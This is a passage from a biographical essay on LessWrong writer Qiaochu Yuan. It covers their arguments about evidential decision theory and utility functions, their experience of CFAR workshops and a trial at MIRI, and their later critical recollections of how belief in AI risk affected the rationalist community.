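nsheppard also complained that anyone can turn an ordinary situation into the smoking lesion by postulating "mysterious correlations", and asked for a realistic example. Another commenter supplied an awkward one. Someone wakes in a dark bedroom with no clock. In the past they have always gone back to sleep before seven and got up after seven, which is also when their boss gets up. The diagram of causes has the same shape as the one nsheppard had drawn for Newcomb's problem, so the same reasoning seems to recommend staying in bed to make it likelier that the boss is still asleep. nsheppard answered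 that it matters why the person always got up after seven, since those reasons may not apply to someone who decides by EDT. Perhaps so, but an agent still needs some way to tell which correlations will hold for their own choices. This is the problem Yuan had raised, and nobody in the thread solved it.

### The retraction

Yuan is not known to have retracted the argument, though a later comment under Yuan's post can give the impression that this happened. The comment expresses agreement with a post's arguments "even though the OP [original poster] eventually retracted them". The commenter was repeating a remark they had made about a different post, *Does evidential decision theory really fail Solomon's Problem?*, whose arguments were retracted by its author, the LessWrong user AlexMennen.

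AlexMennen's reason still matters for Yuan's argument. In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the $1 million only if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, since leaving the $1,000 would bring no further good news. The predictor foresees this, so the agent never sees the million, even though it has made no mistake in updating. UDT avoids the problem because it tells the agent to choose a policy before looking. The example therefore supports Yuan's guess about where to look for a better theory more than their claim that EDT only needed more careful updating.

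### What philosophers have since said about EDT

Philosophers still disagree about EDT, and some of the newer objections do not involve lesions or predictors. David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis, but think Newcomb's problem does not show he was right, because some rival theories also recommend taking one box. They offer a new case instead. Vassend, in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, describes a class of examples that involve no Newcomb-style correlation and that CDT can model adequately but EDT cannot.

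Other writers are closer to Yuan's view. Knab (2018), in *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology*, argues that the distinction between the two theories is "overblown at best". DiGiovanni, in *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, describes a version of EDT in which the agent conditions on their brain going through the process of deciding and on everything else they know, including their own reasoning. This is much like Yuan's idea that an agent should take into account why they are considering an act.

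In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz criticises functional decision theory, a successor to TDT. In one of his examples, a blackmailer threatens someone because it would be rational for the victim to pay. A victim known to be irrational enough to refuse would be safer. Philosophers have traditionally taken such cases to show that people sometimes benefit from being irrational, rather than that refusing is rational.

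### "Against utility functions"

In *Against utility functions*, posted on 19 June 2014, Yuan proposed that people stop talking about utility functions in the context of human ethics. Yuan thought the idea was at best an occasionally useful metaphor, and at worst made people who took it too seriously worse at reasoning about ethics. In what Yuan called a "soft failure", people think they know their utility function and say bizarre things about what it implies they should do. In a "hard failure", which Yuan hoped was uncommon, they actually do those things.

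Yuan limited the proposal to people, pointing out that LessWrong's original essays on utility functions were meant to help readers reason about how AIs would behave. In the post, Yuan did not dispute that use or give an opinion on how dangerous such AIs might be.

The post also contains little argument. When a commenter complained about this, Yuan said they were deliberately keeping the "burden of quality" low so that they would post at all. Another commenter asked for examples of people misusing utility functions. The reply linked to a comment about utilitarianism, but someone else noticed that this comment did not mention utility functions. The post describes a plausible failure but does not show that it was common.

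### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows

The main case for utility functions is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between gambles. It assumes four things:

1. **Completeness:** for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity:** an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
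4. **Independence:** mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not show that people's preferences satisfy the axioms, or that anyone who has a utility function knows what it is.

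Many people's preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory. In the Allais paradox, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain $1 million first and the chance of $5 million second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million), and the second implies that it is smaller, so no utility function fits both choices. One commenter observed that intelligent people stick to such choices even after someone explains the conflict, and tentatively suggested that the axioms were at fault.

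Yuan called the theorem "much weaker than it initially appears" and said that people constantly violate its hidden assumptions. According to Yuan, it assumes that an agent knows probabilities and utilities to arbitrary precision, can calculate with them in time to act, and makes a single plan for all eternity at the start.

This misdescribes the theorem. A commenter replied that these are requirements for an agent who makes decisions by consulting an explicit utility function, whereas the theorem is only about what consistent preferences look like. Another pointed out that planning as you go is mathematically equivalent to making one plan at the start that covers everything you might learn, but conceded that making that plan could take a huge amount of computation. With ten yes-or-no observations before a decision, the plan has to cover 1,024 cases. Yuan thanked them for the explanation and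 answered that people don't even approximately do this. That is a good objection to using the theorem as a guide to life, which is what Yuan was really arguing against.

### The best replies

One commenter argued that LessWrong's essays had also presented decision theory as an ideal for people, and that giving up utility functions would mean giving up the usual definition of that ideal. The commenter proposed instead that people should not act as if they had a utility function until they know how to find the right one, because having the wrong values is often worse than being irrational. This position keeps the ideal and accepts most of Yuan's practical advice. In the textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality*, Schwarz similarly writes that real people are not expected utility maximisers, but that the model could still describe something for them to aspire to.

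Another reply was to weaken the ideal. Someone with only partial preferences can still rank some acts above others, and can still choose irrationally by picking an act they consider worse than another. They can notice this without having a utility function.

The best-known argument for consistency is that inconsistent people lose money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap and end up with what they started with, three cents poorer. Yuan almost certainly wrote a reply calling such "Dutch book" arguments unimportant in practice, since you can refuse bets from people you don't trust. When someone objected that people can also do this to themselves, for instance by going round in anxious loops, the answer was that consistency helps only if you are right about your utility function. Otherwise "inconsistency can be a hedge against making extremely bad decisions".

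The strongest argument in the discussion for Yuan's position is that consistently following one mistaken formula may lead someone to do something terrible, while acting on several conflicting intuitions will waste some effort. Yuan showed similar caution in another LessWrong comment, describing following ordinary cultural habits as a "low-variance strategy", which avoids many disasters even if it rarely leads to great success, and questioning everything as a high-variance one.

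Abram Demski, whose work was a starting point for the July 2013 workshop, later made a different argument from Yuan's in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He stays close to standard expected utility theory and objects to a particular view of it that he calls "reductive utility". He is concerned with what it means for a rational agent to have preferences, whereas Yuan worried about what happens when people think they have already written down their own.

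## Rationality training and what Yuan said about AI risk

Yuan had spent about a year and a half around CFAR by the time they posted "Against utility functions". Salamon had invited them to its January 2013 workshop. Yuan wrote two LessWrong posts about the workshop, one soon afterwards and the other in February 2014, but did not discuss AI risk in either.

### The January 2013 workshop

Yuan found the workshop "totally awesome", but admitted in *Thoughts on the January CFAR workshop* that this was weak evidence that it had achieved its goals. Most of the lessons Yuan listed were about understanding one's own mind. People could apply epistemic rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs, to their own motives as well as to big questions such as the existence of God.

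Yuan thought introspection too unreliable to reveal those motives directly, so they suggested an indirect test. Someone who thinks they do X to bring about Y imagines that Y has already happened and asks whether they would still want to do X. For example, someone who says they go to conferences to find collaborators could imagine already having all the collaborators they need. If they would still want to go, they probably have another reason.

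A class on "againstness" dealt with the tension people feel in a heated argument. Instructors put participants under stress so they could practise calming down by opening their posture, breathing deeply and working out why the other person's behaviour made sense to that person. Yuan had already used the physical exercises several times when they described them.

They also came home planning to write more down, because paper doesn't have the limits of working memory, and to send timed emails to their future self. They hoped this would make them think of their past selves as people they didn't want to let down. Yuan summed up the curriculum as techniques for being more "agenty", roughly more deliberate in pursuing one's goals. The participants seemed to share an ability to "go meta", using their brains to improve how they used their brains. Yuan suspected that CFAR's training would not work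 for most people unless they learned this first.

### What had changed after a year

A commenter had asked Yuan to report back on whether the effects lasted. Yuan replied in 2014 that the workshop had been very good for them, but that they still used few of the techniques because many were a chore. The main one they kept was the "next action", which means replacing a vague item on a to-do list, such as "taxes", with the next physical step.

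Yuan thought the larger benefit was a change of attitude. They had seen themselves as good at mathematics and absent-minded about everything else, and had used this as an excuse not to think hard about practical matters. Their example was a bathroom sink that drained slowly. They cleaned the strainer, which didn't help, and in the past they might have stopped there. This time they looked for something that would reach further down and cleared the pipe with the handle of a plunger. They had also begun to record what they were doing every half hour, and found that they controlled less of their time than they had thought.

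One reader objected that Yuan seemed to have benefited more from being around intelligent, like-minded people than from anything CFAR taught. Salamon replied that the change Yuan described was what CFAR was aiming for, and that it happened much more often at workshops than when people spent as much time with similarly intelligent people elsewhere. She compared the techniques to a first programming language. A student practises loops and syntax but also learns to think like a programmer, and so picks up a second language faster. CFAR's instructors did not really use the techniques in the form they taught, but taught them as exercises towards something harder to describe, including an expectation that problems have solutions and that impressive skills are made of simple parts.

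The reader accepted this. Yuan also agreed with Salamon, and added that they had been around clever people for much of their life, but that most of those people hadn't thought about developing techniques until recently.

Salamon's explanation is plausible, but her comparison is an impression. CFAR's participants were also unusual in more than intelligence, since people who spend several days at a self-improvement workshop already want to change. Another commenter made nearly this point, observing that universities are full of intelligent people with little general desire to improve themselves. Yuan acknowledged being a poor test case too, because they lived in Berkeley and had many chances to stay in touch with CFAR. The reader who had raised the objection suggested comparing Yuan with participants who had travelled from elsewhere.

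Yuan later became more critical. In a comment that appears to date from 2019 or after, they recalled gradually becoming averse to every CFAR technique they had tried, and never using them on their own. This is harsher than the retrospective, although Yuan may not have counted next actions as a CFAR technique, since they came from an existing productivity system, Getting Things Done. Yuan now thought the techniques had never been "meta enough" to deal with the habits that stop people from looking at their problems in the first place. They called this deeply ironic, and it contrasts oddly with 2013, when the participants had impressed them by going meta.

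### "Privileging the Question"

Yuan's most popular post of these years, from April 2013, has 223 points and 312 comments. Its title adapts "privileging the hypothesis", Yudkowsky's term for singling out one explanation without enough evidence to justify considering it ahead of the others. For example, a detective privileges a hypothesis by asking whether a particular resident of a large city committed a murder when nothing connects that person to the crime.

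Yuan argued that people can make the same mistake with questions. For instance, American news organisations constantly ask whether Congress should pass stricter gun laws. Yuan guessed that they choose such questions to attract an audience rather than to find the most important ones. Attention is limited, so time spent on someone else's question leaves less for a better one. Being careful doesn't help, because a person can reason impeccably about gun laws without asking where the question came from. Yuan suspected that academics had a similar problem, since they often work on whatever interests their supervisor or is easiest to publish.

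The remedy was to ask what you plan to do with the answer. Planning to do nothing with it is a bad sign, although Yuan made an exception for curiosity about mathematics and science.

The post mentions existential risk as a question that many LessWrong readers would probably rank among the most important, but Yuan didn't give their own view of how large the risk was. Still, the argument gives graduate students a reason to look beyond the problems their department favours, which is what MIRI wanted mathematicians to do.

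The argument also applies to LessWrong. Many readers were thinking about AI risk because they had read about it in Yudkowsky's essays, and most of them could do little with an answer except donate. The question could still be worth asking, but a reader who followed Yuan's advice would have had to examine the topics popular on LessWrong as well as those in the newspapers.

### Rationality as a high-variance strategy

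In a comment of uncertain date, posted as Qiaochu_Yuan, Yuan called ordinary cultural habits a "low-variance strategy" because cultures have had a long time to discard harmful ideas, and none tells people to put their hands in fires. The habits that LessWrong readers came up with instead could be much better or much worse.

Yuan thought that even people who are good at this might end up in trouble, stereotypically by joining a cult. Yuan concluded that most people are probably right to be put off by how weird LessWrong's style of rationality seems. In another comment, also of uncertain date, Yuan said that believing arguments exposes people below a certain level of rationality to "bad epistemic luck", and that a bias towards the status quo protects them from it.

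Both comments apply to the argument for AI risk, though neither is about AI. That argument has several plausible steps leading to a conclusion that could reorganise someone's life. A person who distrusts all such arguments will be safe from the bad ones but will also ignore a good one. If AI really does threaten everyone, keeping ordinary habits won't make that person any safer. Yuan's advice therefore works better for diets and careers than for deciding whether the world faces a catastrophe.

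Knowing when Yuan wrote the comment about cults would be useful, because in 2013 it would have been a warning from someone who had just joined the community, whereas a few years later it might have described what they had seen.

### Statements about AI risk from 2013 to 2018

Only a few of Yuan's known statements from these years are about AI risk, though there may be others among their many comments. In the known statements, Yuan does not give a probability of catastrophe or a date for AGI, or recommend for or against donating to MIRI. In July 2013, Yuan thought that possible harm justified delaying publication of a workshop result, but did not say what the harm was.

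The most direct remark about MIRI comes from a late 2016 discussion on the forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Participants were debating whether to exclude someone whom several of them accused of dishonest self-promotion. One objection was that such a policy might once have excluded MIRI. Qiaochu_Yuan thought this was a bad comparison, because critics would mostly have attacked MIRI for being weird, while the person in question was promoting an organisation in a normal way that other members disliked.

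Yuan then added that excluding MIRI at some point might have been reasonable "in expectation", meaning given what people could have known at the time. Any rule for removing bad actors will sometimes remove good ones and miss bad ones, so a single mistake is not a strong argument against it.

This remark is closer to a defence of MIRI than an attack, though it sounds like an attack out of context. The argument works only if the movement was better off keeping MIRI, so that turning it away would have been a mistake. Yuan may have accepted that premise only for the sake of argument, but they were willing to say in public that a sensible outsider could have turned MIRI away.

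Yuan once advised LessWrong readers to pay less attention to what people believe and more to what they do. Yuan's own actions provide more evidence than their statements. Yuan kept working with CFAR and eventually tried out for a job at MIRI.

### CFAR, Arbital and a trial at MIRI

After teaching at a workshop in July 2013, Yuan remained an occasional volunteer instructor and mentor at CFAR. A former staff member, who worked there from October 2015 to October 2018, listed Yuan among the notable part-timers of that period who were welcome at the weekly colloquium. By May 2017 CFAR had spent several months training Yuan and other new instructors. That June the new group was to run CFAR's first workshop in Seattle without the core staff.

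When Arbital approached Yuan in 2016, they said they would think about it, and made at most a few small edits. In the comment that compared the site with Math StackExchange, written after LessWrong's relaunch, Qiaochu_Yuan also objected to Arbital's format. Arbital wanted long sequences of explanations built from separate pages, and Yuan could see two ways of contributing, both unattractive:

- They could write a few pages of a sequence. Readers would then have to understand other people's pages first, and Yuan would have to fit into a framework they might not like.
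- They could write a whole sequence. That meant keeping everything the reader had already learned in mind while writing each new page, and guessing where an unknown audience would get confused.

Yuan would have felt differently about explaining logarithms to individual people, one after another. Yuan thought Arbital was plausibly an important project, and admitted to having felt mild pressure in 2016 to sound enthusiastic. So they did not take on every task that people in this community considered important, and in this case the kind of work seems to have mattered more to Yuan than the cause.

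Yuan's LessWrong profile describes them as trialling at MIRI for the position of "machine learning living library". The job was to keep up with new results in machine learning and explain them to MIRI's researchers. The profile line is undated, but MIRI advertised the job at the end of 2017, so the trial probably took place around then or in 2018. Its outcome is unclear.

The trial suggests more strongly than the workshops do that Yuan thought MIRI's work was worth doing, since reading large numbers of machine learning papers for a safety institute is less obviously enjoyable than a week of proofs. This isn't conclusive, because the job also suited someone who liked learning technical material and answering particular people's questions.

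### The posts of early 2018

Yuan's six posts between January and March 2018 are mostly about learning and self-improvement. "Paper Trauma" starts from Critch's view that people should use paper, especially large sheets, much more to help them think. Yuan said CFAR encouraged this at its workshops, and it had been one of Yuan's own resolutions in 2013. "Rationalist Lent" invited readers to give something up for 40 days as an experiment, and a second post at the end of March asked how it had gone. "Are you the rider or the elephant?" asked whether people identify with the deliberate part of their mind or the fast, intuitive part.

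"The Math Learning Experiment", posted on 21 March, describes how Yuan and a few volunteers brought together a group of CFAR alumni. Half of them tutored the other half in mathematics or computer science while paying close attention to what was happening. Yuan had missed this kind of teaching at Arbital, explaining things to one particular learner.

Of the six posts, only "Deciphering China's AI Dream", on 18 March, was about AI. It links to a report of the same name, which sets China's AI strategy in the context of its earlier plans for science and technology. Yuan's post opens with the report's summary and received two comments, compared with 32 for the tutoring experiment three days later. The post shows that Yuan was following AI policy as well as mathematics, though people share links for many reasons and a report on Chinese strategy need not concern extinction.

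### Later recollections

Yuan has since described the effect of believing in AI risk much more vividly than they did in any known statement from the time. They gave these later accounts in hindsight, after becoming disillusioned with the community.

Several LessWrong comments from around 2019 already show the change. Yuan had mostly given up on Berkeley's rationalists as a community to live in. Yuan thought something was deeply wrong with the community, and that this had to do with how "the Mission" affected people's psychology. The Mission seems to mean the project of saving the world, chiefly from AI. In February of that year, Yuan had written a 20-page document about the community's problems and shared it privately.

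In another comment, Yuan worried that most of the ambition among rationalists and effective altruists did not come from compassion. Yuan said that wanting to feel special and be liked had driven them for most of their own time in those communities. They also withdrew an earlier opinion about "timelines" (forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive) and now suspected that such estimates were "mostly just noise". It is unclear what the earlier opinion was.

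The fullest account is in a March 2023 Bloomberg feature, which the EA Forum thread *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* quotes at length. According to the feature, Yuan left their PhD once they began "sincerely entertaining" the idea that AI could wipe out humanity within 20 years. They also stopped planning for retirement and drifted away from friends who were not devoting themselves to preventing the catastrophe. Yuan recalled an unspoken feeling that the group had been chosen to see the truth and save the world. Yuan said that people convinced they can help prevent the end of the world become easy to manipulate, because the belief "really distorts your ability to care about anything else".

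This is the only known account of how near Yuan thought the danger was, and the 20 years are the journalist's paraphrase. The feature says that Yuan started spending time with rationalists in 2013, but not when they began to take the idea seriously. Twenty years from 2013 would be 2033, close to the median that Muehlhauser attributed to Yudkowsky that summer and about three decades before Muehlhauser's own. Yuan could also have sincerely entertained the idea without thinking it likely, since people can reasonably change their plans over a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

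The recollection is hard to match with what Yuan wrote early on. In the 2014 retrospective, Yuan described having more interesting thoughts and making better jokes around CFAR's staff and participants, and gave no hint of abandoned plans. Yuan may have started taking the risk seriously only later, omitted it from a post about a rationality workshop, or come to see those years differently after leaving. Yuan's later criticism is mostly about what the belief does to people. It could be correct even if the danger is real, since a real emergency can also be used to manipulate people.

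People who knew the community disputed the feature, but their arguments have little bearing on Yuan's account of what it was like to believe that the world might end. A commenter on the EA Forum with first-hand experience of the Bay Area scene called the feature's picture of it "fairly misleading", mainly because it gave few dates and so made old incidents look current. On LessWrong, the replies to *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* mostly concern the feature's allegations of sexual misconduct, including whether misconduct was any more common in the community than elsewhere.

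Two other insiders described something similar. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told Bloomberg that she had never understood how people could tell whether their work was making AI safer. She said that when high-status members called AI risk vital, others deferred to them.

A participant reposted on the EA Forum a comment Salamon had written about a different dispute. In it, she said she had once thought it acceptable for organisations in the community to promote simplified stories that kept people working toward the same goals. She had since changed her mind and noticed "something-like-doublethink" in her earlier beliefs.
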